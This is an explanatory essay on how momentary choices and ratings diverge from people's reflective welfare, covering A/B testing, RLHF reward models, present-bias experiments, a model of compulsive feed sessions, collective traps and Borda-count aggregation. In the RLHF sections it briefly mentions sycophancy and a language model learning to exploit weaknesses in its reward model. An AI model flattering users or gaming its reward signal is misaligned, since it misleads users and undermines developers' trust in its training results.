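# Momentary preferences, reflective welfare and the choice of objectives for products and AI training

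## What do momentary preferences, their sum and reflective welfare mean?

Companies that run websites, sell food or train AI models often learn what people want by watching what they choose. A momentary preference is what a person chooses, or says they like, when choosing or just after a single use. Reflective welfare is how well people's lives go, as they themselves judge it after thinking about it. People can choose or like a product in the moment and later judge that it is bad for their lives.

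In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party host who puts out a bowl of crisps. The guests eat nearly all of them before they notice, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. Some guests may love crisps and want more. Others may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach, even as they take another handful. If the host assumes that guests want whatever they eat, each refill makes things worse for this second group. The same assumption does no harm with a bowl of salad. The host cannot tell from an empty bowl alone whether the guests want a refill, and Kleinberg and his co-authors build a formal model of online platforms on that difficulty.

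### Behaviour, ratings and considered judgement

Three kinds of evidence could help the host, and people often confuse them.

Behaviour is what the guests do. Online, companies usually measure it as engagement, which is how much people use a product, counted in clicks, time spent, replies or return visits. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. The inference assumes that people do what they want to do, and that assumption can fail in ordinary settings. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working. The service plays one track after another until the listener stops it, and it earns more the longer the session lasts. The length of the session shows when the listener stopped the music, but not whether the music helped with the work.

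An in-the-moment rating is a judgement that a person states, such as a thumbs-up, a mark out of five or a choice between two answers. A guest who is asked about the crisps they are eating may sincerely call them delicious. This rules out absent-minded eating, but the guest is still judging the crisps while eating them.

A reflective judgement is what a person endorses after thinking, with relevant information and some distance from the choice. The guest might say the next morning that one bowl would have been enough. A hindsight rating is similar, but the person gives it once they know the consequences, for instance after following advice and seeing how it turned out. Philosophers disagree about how much reflection is needed before such a judgement should overrule a choice. The definitions require only that the three can differ, as when people watch things they do not enjoy or endorse exercise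 that they would have rated poorly halfway through.

### The gap in symbols

Let x be an outcome that a designer can bring about, such as a rule for refilling the bowl, a ranking of posts or a chatbot's way of answering. Person i's momentary score for x is m_i(x), which can be the number of handfuls eaten, minutes watched or thumbs-up clicked. Their reflective value, w_i(x), is the number they would give x on reflection, and designers rarely observe it.

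An aggregate objective is a single score that adds or averages signals from many users. Here it is the sum of everyone's m_i(x), and the designer picks the outcome with the largest total. Call that outcome x_m, and call the outcome with the largest total of reflective values x_w. The gap is the reflective welfare that people lose because the designer chose x_m:

gap = Σ w_i(x_w) − Σ w_i(x_m)

The gap cannot be negative, because x_w has the largest reflective total by definition. It can be zero even when momentary scores are poor measures of welfare, if the same option has the largest total on both measures. A proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing that matters, only has to rank the best option first.

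This example uses invented numbers for three guests, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Their momentary scores are the number of handfuls they eat, and their reflective values are the marks out of ten they give the next day.

| Outcome | Handfuls (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Total | Marks next day (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill the crisps all evening | 9, 8, 4 | 21 | 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| Put out one bowl of crisps | 5, 5, 4 | 14 | 6, 6, 4 | 16 |
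| Refill a salad all evening | 3, 3, 5 | 11 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |

A host who counts handfuls refills the crisps, but would put out only one bowl if they knew the marks. Refilling lowers the total mark from 16 to 9, a loss of 7. Ana and Ben, who took most of the handfuls, bear the whole loss. Cleo has no inner conflict about crisps and loses nothing.

Adding up the marks assumes that welfare can be compared between people, so that one point for Ana is worth as much as one point for Cleo. If Cleo's marks belong on a scale ten times as wide, multiplying them by ten changes the totals to 45, 52 and 60, and the salad wins. Adding a constant to all of Cleo's marks would not change the ranking, since every total would rise by the same amount. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a sum of welfare needs a common unit across people but not a common zero.

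People have long disputed whether such a unit exists. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that the difficulty depends largely on what welfare is. Comparison is hardest if welfare is a feeling that only the person having it can experience. It is easier if welfare means getting what one wants, but then a modest person content with cheap food counts as no worse off than someone whom only caviar will satisfy, which may seem unfair. The problem is smaller when everyone does better, by their own judgement, under one outcome than under another, because nobody then has to weigh one person against another. Adding up momentary scores also requires such a unit, though this is rarely mentioned. For example, a total of minutes watched gives the most weight to whoever has the most free time.

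### How companies tune products with A/B tests

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on live users. The company assigns each user to the existing version of a product or a changed one, keeps them on that version across visits, records what they do and compares the averages. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a simple case from Microsoft's property site. The team tested six designs of a box that invited visitors to find a home, and judged them by average revenue per user. The winning design raised revenue by almost 10%.

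The measure that decides such a test is called the overall evaluation criterion, and it may be one metric or a weighted mixture of several. Most of the metrics measure user behaviour. According to Bing's own account of testing at Microsoft's search engine, this is because there is no questionnaire, so engineers infer which version worked better from what people type and click. When the criterion is an average over users, the winning version is the x with the larger total of m_i(x), because the average is that total divided by the number of users.

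Each test settles a small choice, but companies run many of them. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, drew on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. They report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. When a company adopts a change, it tests later changes against the updated product, so over the years the product moves towards whatever the criterion measures.

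The criterion can measure the wrong thing. Kohavi and his team at Microsoft saw this when a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the ordinary results were so bad that people clicked on more advertisements. Both measures matched goals that Bing's executives had set, so a team that judged the experiment by them alone would have kept the bug. Kohavi and his colleagues recommended counting sessions per user instead, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing's later criterion weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience.

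Evidence collected by Sigerson and colleagues suggests that short tests seldom mislead about their own long-run target. The experts largely agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short run and the long run. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Known exceptions include changes to how a platform treats content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments. This is good evidence that a week of behaviour predicts later behaviour. It does not settle whether users endorse what they are doing, because the long-run outcome is usually behaviour too, such as the number of people who still use the service each day six months later, which includes people whether or not they are glad to be using it.

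### How RLHF trains a language model

Developers of language models face a similar problem, since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns a score from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model on examples until it can answer questions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would rate higher. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher predicted scores.

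In each comparison, a person sees a question and two answers and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that its information might be out of date and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Developers ask people to compare two answers because it is much easier than writing an ideal one.

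The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person will pick answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. For each comparison, the training process computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the answer the person picked. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88%, and about 2.1 if it was 12%. Training adjusts the reward model until the average penalty over all the comparisons is as small as possible.

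The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

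In the last step the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

objective = average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

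RLHF pools many people's choices without adding up how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating a rival answer. The notation above still works if m_i(x) means the share of rival answers that person i ranks below x, but someone who slightly prefers an answer then counts as much as someone who badly needs it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to the impression that chatbots give "the safe average", since a Borda count favours answers that few people dislike. According to Lambert, even when raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, developers commonly reduce the mark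 to a win or loss before training.

These picks are in-the-moment ratings, because the person usually judges an answer right after reading it, before anyone has acted on it. One known risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. RLHF is now only part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers now directly reward correct answers in mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the result. RLHF remains the main tool for style, tone and other qualities that no program can check.

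### Why designers rely on momentary signals

Clicks and viewing times cost almost nothing to collect because the product records them anyway, and they arrive within days and in huge numbers. Paying people for their judgements is more expensive. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for human comparisons that runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. Asking people months later whether a product had improved their lives would be even slower, and many would not reply.

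Designers also have good reason to distrust their own taste. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. Letting users decide can be humbler and more respectful than letting a product manager decide. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions mean happier users as long as impulse plays no part in the decision to stay. But when impulse influences that decision, even a platform that aims only to make its users happy can make them worse off, because it misreads their behavior.

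The gap has two sources. The first is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, which leads them to reverse their plans when the moment arrives. The resulting choices carry an internality, a cost to the person's later self that they ignored when choosing. The second is externalities, the costs or benefits to others that the chooser's own score leaves out. At worst, externalities create a collective trap, in which each person does best by joining in even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

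## Why do people choose things they later wish they had not?

Suppose Ana asks a party host in the afternoon to put out only one bowl of crisps, then eats more of them than anyone else that evening. She knew how crisps taste and how she feels after too many. But when she is eating, the pleasure of the next handful is immediate and the discomfort is still hours away. Present bias can explain this reversal. Hunger and other passing states can contribute, as can impulse, when people take the next item without deciding to.

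### Present bias

Economists often write present bias as a formula. Here u₀ is the benefit a person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the benefits in later periods:

value = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The number δ (delta) represents ordinary impatience. It is at most 1 and reduces the value of a benefit a little more for each period of waiting. The number β (beta), also at most 1, reduces the value of every benefit that is not immediate. *Four days later in Cincinnati*, a paper on testing such formulas, describes β as a "one time" discount. Phelps and Pollak proposed the formula in 1968, and Laibson, O'Donoghue and Rabin popularised it three decades later.

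If β is 1, postponing two options by a week multiplies the value of both by the same amount, so a person still prefers the same one and has no reason to change plans. If β is below 1, plans can reverse. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give an example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. They call an option a virtue if it is worth less than the alternative at first but more in the long run, and a vice if the opposite holds.

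| Option | First benefit | Later benefit | Value if it starts now | Value if it starts one period from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 25 | 200 | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 |
| Vice | 100 | 100 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

The vice is 75 better at first and 100 worse later. In advance, β halves both numbers, so the person plans to choose the virtue. When the moment comes, β halves only the later loss, to 50, which is less than the gain of 75, so the person chooses the vice. The half of the loss that the person ignores in that decision is the internality. More generally, with δ = 1, people give in to a temptation they had planned to resist whenever its immediate gain is smaller than the later cost but larger than β times that cost.

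Estimates of β vary with the setting. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a set of lecture slides by Laibson (2010), reports a β of 0.70 and a yearly δ of 0.96, from a model he and two colleagues fitted to household finances. At these values, people discount the coming year by about 40% and later years by about 4% each, which would explain why the same household saves for retirement and borrows on a credit card at 14%. Present bias can also appear within minutes. In an experiment with very thirsty people, 60% preferred some juice at once to twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by 20 minutes, only 30% took the smaller amount.

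### Choosing for now and choosing for later

Read and van Leeuwen tested for reversals with free snacks. They asked 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. The options were either healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and borrelnoten, a salty Dutch nut snack). A week later the researchers came back and, without mentioning the first choice, asked which snack each person wanted to have now. If people felt bound by their earlier choice, the researchers told them they could have any snack.

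The researchers also varied hunger by making each visit either just after lunch, when most people were full, or late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. This gave four groups of 50.

| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrived | Chose fruit a week ahead | Switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack | Switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
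| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Across all four groups, about half the participants chose fruit for the following week, but only about one in six took it when the time came. About 70 people switched away from fruit and about five switched to it, whereas random changes of mind would have led many to switch towards fruit as well. Laibson's slides simplify the result to 74% choosing fruit for next week and 70% choosing chocolate for today. Those figures match only the group that was full both times, and the 70% covers all the unhealthy snacks, not just chocolate.

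The table also shows that people misjudge what they will want. Among those who would be hungry when the snack arrived, 22% of the people who were hungry when they chose ahead picked fruit, against 44% of those who had just eaten lunch. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, meaning that people find it hard to imagine wanting what they do not want at the moment. The gap cannot explain the switching, because the people who were hungry on both occasions knew how hunger felt when they made their plans, and nine of the 11 who had chosen fruit still gave it up. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

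Plans still had some effect. Among people who had planned to eat fruit but were hungry when the time came, those who had made the plan while hungry and those who had made it while full were equally likely to abandon it. But more of the people who chose after lunch had planned on fruit, so more of them ended up eating it.

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, found a similar shift with films. Participants chose from 24 videos, including lowbrow films such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and highbrow ones such as *Schindler's List*. By Laibson's account, 66% picked a lowbrow film for that night, 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. A second experiment used lottery tickets, with instant-win tickets as the vice and tickets for a later draw as the virtue. It also confirmed that people choose more virtues when they choose everything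 at once than when they choose each item when its time comes.

Present bias is probably not the only cause of the film result. People who choose several things together tend to pick a mixture, so someone who picks a comedy for tonight may add *Schindler's List* for variety. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman also predicted and found this effect. The snack experiment is cleaner evidence of present bias because each person chose only one snack at a time.

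Outside the laboratory the effect is much smaller. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) analyses four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Each customer kept a ranked list of films to receive, held up to three discs at a time and paid no late fees. Customers therefore ranked films in advance, but decided in the moment which of the discs they had at home to watch.

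The researchers paid 145 volunteers to rate a sample of films on how far each was a "should" film, with mainly long-term benefits, or a "want" film, with mainly short-term ones. They used the ratings of the 500 films that Quickflix also stocked to predict scores for its whole catalogue from genre, age and other features. Customers kept "should" films slightly longer than "want" films. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Among 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, customers returned the later rental first in 13.3% of cases when the earlier one was more of a "should" film, and in 11.3% of cases when it was less of one.

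Two percentage points probably understates the effect, because in some of those pairs customers had watched the first film before the second arrived and so could not reverse. But when Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, only 55% showed the expected pattern in how long they kept films.

Customers might keep a serious film longer without making a mistake. They might like it more and watch it twice, but "should" films were less popular on average, and customers still kept them longer after the researchers accounted for popularity. Customers might also save a documentary for the rare evening when it suits their mood. Milkman and colleagues doubt this explanation because the delay shrank as customers gained experience, whereas a sensible habit should have lasted. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned films out of order, 64.5% said the "want" film was more appealing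 at the time, while 31.4% said they had been saving the other one, which may not have been a mistake.

None of these studies asked people afterwards which choices they stood by. Some people accept penalties to prevent such reversals, which is better evidence that they regard them as mistakes. Laibson describes a proofreading experiment in which participants could set themselves deadlines, with a fine of $1 for each day of delay, and 37 of 51 did so. They earned $13, compared with $5 for people who had only a final deadline. But often few people accept such penalties. When researchers offered smokers an account whose money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later, 11% accepted.

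### A model of a session that runs too long

In the snack and film studies, people stopped to choose. On a feed of posts or videos the next item is already there, and people may go on to it without making any decision. Kleinberg and colleagues model the user of such a feed as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. The forward-looking self cares about the session as a whole and about what else the person could be doing. Four numbers describe the session:

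- v, the value of an average item to the forward-looking self while it is still interested
- W, the outside option, meaning what the person would gain by spending the time an item takes on something else
- q, the span, or the chance after each item that the forward-looking self is still interested
- p, the moreishness, or the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave

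The session has two phases. In the first, the forward-looking self is interested and gains v − W from each item. This phase always has one item, and it has a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q).

In the second phase the forward-looking self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and the expected number is p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p). Each of these items gives the forward-looking self nothing and costs it W. Putting the two phases together gives:

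expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app, taking the second phase into account. If expected welfare is negative, the person stays away, and both length and welfare are zero.

Take W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The first phase then lasts five items on average and is worth 5.

| Moreishness p | Expected unwanted items | Expected session length | Expected welfare |
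|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 if the person used the app | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 5/6, sessions double in length and their benefit falls to zero. Beyond 5/6, the person quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any starting values that make the app worth using, if a platform can change only moreishness, sessions are longest exactly where welfare reaches zero. A team tracking engagement would see it rise steadily and then collapse. This could explain why some people spend hours a day on a service and then delete their accounts.

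### Better content or more compulsive content

Suppose an A/B test shows that a new ranking lengthens the average session from five items to nine. In the example, raising p from 0 to 0.8 would have this effect and would cut welfare from 5 to 1. Raising q from 0.8 to 8/9, with p still at 0, would also lengthen sessions to nine items, but would raise welfare to 9. Running the test on more users would measure the average session length more precisely, but would not show which change had occurred.

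This is why a platform can misread its users even without a profit motive. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in written by a well-meaning outsider would fail in the same way if it re-ranked posts by the user's past activity. Removing advertising would not fix the error, although a company that earns money from each extra minute users spend has less reason to look for it.

Other behaviour can help distinguish the two cases. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness has probably risen. If a platform inserts a reminder to take a break and many people leave as soon as they see it, they were probably already in the second phase, since people who were still interested would mostly carry on.

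Longer sessions can also leave users worse off when no impulse is involved. Suppose a cookery site replaces one clear video with a long series that takes more time to reach the point. If v falls from 2 to 1.4 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, with p staying at 0, sessions grow from five items to ten, but welfare drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value per item.

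Gripping content is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness is not always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case in which v rises with p. Suppose v equals 2 + 0.8p in the example. With no moreishness, welfare is 5 as before. At p = 0.5, each item is worth 2.4. The first phase then adds 7 to welfare and the second subtracts 1, leaving 6, which is the most the platform can achieve for the user. A thriller that keeps someone up for one extra episode may be worth it if being gripping makes the whole series better. But a platform that maximises session length will push p to about 0.90, where sessions last more than 13 items and welfare is zero again. Removing everything gripping would therefore make this user worse off, but by less than maximising session length would.

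### What the model takes for granted

The formula for welfare counts only the forward-looking self's gains and losses, which is a moral judgement that the mathematics cannot justify. At p = 0.8, the person watches four items on average after their interest has ended. If the impulsive self enjoyed those items, and that enjoyment counted as 0.5 per item, total welfare would be 3 instead of 1. People also don't always favour restraint when they look back. Keinan and Kivetz, in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people's regret about choosing work over pleasure grows as time passes. The self that plans ahead and the self that looks back can disagree, but the model has only one forward-looking self.

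Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that items are independent and identically distributed, so each is drawn from the same mixture regardless of what came before. Their justification is that a session uses only a tiny part of a platform's stock, so the mixture hardly changes while somebody scrolls. But real feeds often show one celebrity video after another, and this clustering can change the results considerably. Suppose p = 0.9 throughout half of a user's sessions and p = 0.7 throughout the other half. The average p is 0.8, but the expected number of unwanted items is 5.7 instead of 4, because the very long sessions raise the expected number more than the short ones lower it. In the worked example this makes expected welfare negative, so a user who could not tell in advance which kind of session was coming would stay away.

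The basic model also assumes that interest stops suddenly at a random moment, however long the person has been watching. This simplification matters less, because Kleinberg and colleagues found that users behaved in much the same way in a version where each item is worth a fixed proportion less than the one before.

The prediction that people quit once welfare falls below zero assumes they know how a visit is likely to affect them. Suppose p is 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.8. They expect a visit to be worth 1, so they open the app, watch 14 items on average and end up 4 worse off than if they had stayed away. For such a user, session length keeps rising past the point where someone who knew p would quit. But Quickflix customers got better at watching their "should" films as they gained experience, which suggests that people can correct this kind of mistake, at least when the evidence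 is as easy to see as an unwatched disc on a shelf.

The model also leaves out habit. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes how much a person wants the next dose, and they treat p as fixed no matter how often someone returns. If regular use raised p, a person could start at 0.5, where a visit is worth 4, and drift towards 5/6, where a visit is worth nothing, even if the platform changed nothing.

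## How can adding up many people's choices give a result most of them reject?

Averaging removes random errors. If a hundred people time the same race by hand, some press the button early and others late, and the average is usually close to the true time. But temptation pushes most people in the same direction, so its effects do not cancel out, however many users a company has. A total of many choices can also mislead when nobody makes a mistake, because one person's choice can harm another, some people care more than others about the result, and some choose more often.

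### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose a company asks users to rate two versions of a product. On reflection, the average user would give version A a 5 and version B a 3. But B is tempting, and people who have just used it rate it 3 points higher than they would on reflection, so its average rating is 6. Individual ratings vary with mood and taste, with a standard deviation of 5. The company has a separate group rate each version and keeps the version with the higher average.

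| Raters per version | Chance that B wins | Chance that B would win without the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 39% |
| 10 | 67% | 19% |
| 100 | 92% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With n raters per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/n), which is 2.2 points for 10 raters and 0.07 for 10,000. B's lead is 1 point, so random variation often hides it with 10 raters but almost never with 10,000. A company with 10,000 raters per version would therefore almost always choose B, the worse version, while a coin toss would choose it only half the time.

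People don't all have to feel the same temptation. If half overrated B by 6 points and the other half judged it accurately, the averages would be the same. B wins in a large sample whenever the average temptation exceeds A's true advantage of 2 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks options by their average value if the errors follow the same distribution for every option. A temptation that affects only B violates this condition. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a similar problem with doctors, who prescribe differently as they tire during the day. Averaging the late-afternoon prescriptions of 10,000 doctors would give a very precise estimate of what tired doctors prescribe, but it wouldn't remove the effect of tiredness.

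### Small costs that fall on everyone

Even people who judge their own interests perfectly can fall into a collective trap, where each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, and each can make a choice that gains them 10 cents but costs every customer, including themselves, 0.02 cents. Making the choice leaves a customer 9.98 cents better off, whatever the others do, so all 1,000 make it. Each then gains 10 cents but bears 1,000 costs of 0.02 cents, or 20 cents in total, and ends up 10 cents worse off than if nobody had made the choice. A customer who gave it up alone would lose another 9.98 cents.

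An A/B test can miss the problem. Suppose the company offers the choice to 500 of the customers and they all take it. Each of the 1,000 customers then bears a cost of 10 cents. The 500 with the choice break even, while the 500 without it lose 10 cents each. The test shows a benefit of 10 cents per customer, but if the company then offers the choice to everyone, everyone loses 10 cents.

The economist Alfred Kahn called this kind of outcome the "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he imagines 100 consumers who each choose option x, which leads the market to a large decision, X. The same people might have voted against X if asked directly. Kahn concluded that a consumer "can be victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

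Many small choices can together remove an option that nobody chose to remove. Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which closed after most travellers switched to cars, buses and planes, although only the train was reliable in all weather. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 residents would each pay $20 a year to have a train available for snowy days, but ride it so rarely that ticket sales fall $15,000 a year short of its costs. The residents value the backup at $20,000 a year, which is more than the shortfall, but the railway sells only journeys, so it can't collect that money and closes.

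### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

People are seldom offered the large decision, so it is hard to show that they would reject it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, put both decisions to American college students in the summer of 2023. Students first chose several times between keeping their TikTok or Instagram account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money. The researchers said they would make a real offer to one student at each university, so a student who exaggerated could lose a deal they wanted.

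The researchers then described a larger study, which would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked each student how much payment they would want for deactivating if all the other participants had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked students to choose for the whole group, including themselves. Students who wanted everyone to deactivate could show how strongly they felt by giving up a payment to make it happen.

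| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted to quit when other participants had offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment given up to make everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would give up money to make everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

Compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, these averages imply that a user is $24 a month worse off with the app and $79 a month worse off as the only person without it. The $55 in the first row is the difference between the two, so it shouldn't be read as what TikTok is worth to its users. Most of what a student would pay is to avoid being left out.

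Students might have given these answers because they dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. To test this, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, and found that users on average wanted to be paid to accept everyone losing the apps. When they asked students who preferred a world without Instagram why they still used it, 76% mentioned the fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok the figures were 40% and 33%, so present bias and impulse probably contribute more to TikTok use.

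The evidence has weaknesses. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The researchers never recruited enough students for the larger study, so no campus quit. Students had put the chance that the study would go ahead at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were, if anything, keener for everyone to quit.

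The measured share of students in a trap also depends on whether the question is about a four-week break or permanent removal. Among TikTok users, 60% would have given up money for everyone to take a four-week break, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would have given up money for the break, and 57% said they would prefer a world without the platform. The experiment is still good evidence that many students are in a trap.

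### Votes that leave out how much people care

Suppose a change to a product gives 60% of users a gain of 1 each and the other 40% a loss of 5 each. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5, or −1.4. If each user picks the version that is better for them, the new version wins 60% to 40%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how this could happen to a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students may never learn how to afford college.

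The reward model in this example has no data on which students are poor. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data. It can be a rater's identity, mood or instructions. Under their Borda count theorem, the reward model ranks each answer by its average chance of being chosen over another answer, whatever the hidden context is.

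A Borda count can give a different result from both a majority vote and an average of people's values. In this invented example, 100 people compare three answers, and C is a clumsier paraphrase of B.

| Answer | Value to 60 people | Value to the other 40 | Average value | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
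| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda score, because everyone prefers it to C. If the developers had left C out, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted chance of beating a random rival equals its actual chance. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted chance, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. They trace the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

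They also explain why near-duplicates like C are a particular problem for language models. A model asked the same question many times often gives the same answer in different words, and the number of versions in the data depends largely on how the developers sampled them. An answer can therefore gain or lose support because of how many paraphrases it competes with.

Borda counts also reward insincere voting. If the 60 people who like A falsely said they preferred C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 40% and A would win.

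A Borda count can still give the better result. Suppose A would seriously harm the other 40 people, giving it a value of −20 to them instead of 3. Its average value would fall to −2, and B would become the best answer. The comparisons would all stay the same, because those 40 people already ranked A last. No method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no such method can always recover the ranking by average value.

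They also tested the effect of hidden context on real data. In one public dataset, some raters had been instructed to pick the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on these comparisons and gave them pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so in 4%. A model trained on both, with no record of which instruction each rater had followed, did so in 25%.

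### What later work adds to the Borda result

The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to score new answers using features they share with old ones. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the score has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, standard training can rank one answer above another even when every voter prefers the second.

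Small decisions about data can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks each answer by how many other answers it beats in a majority vote, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example above, this step would change the winner from B to A. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes that developers choose the rule deliberately, and provides training formulas that imitate several voting rules.

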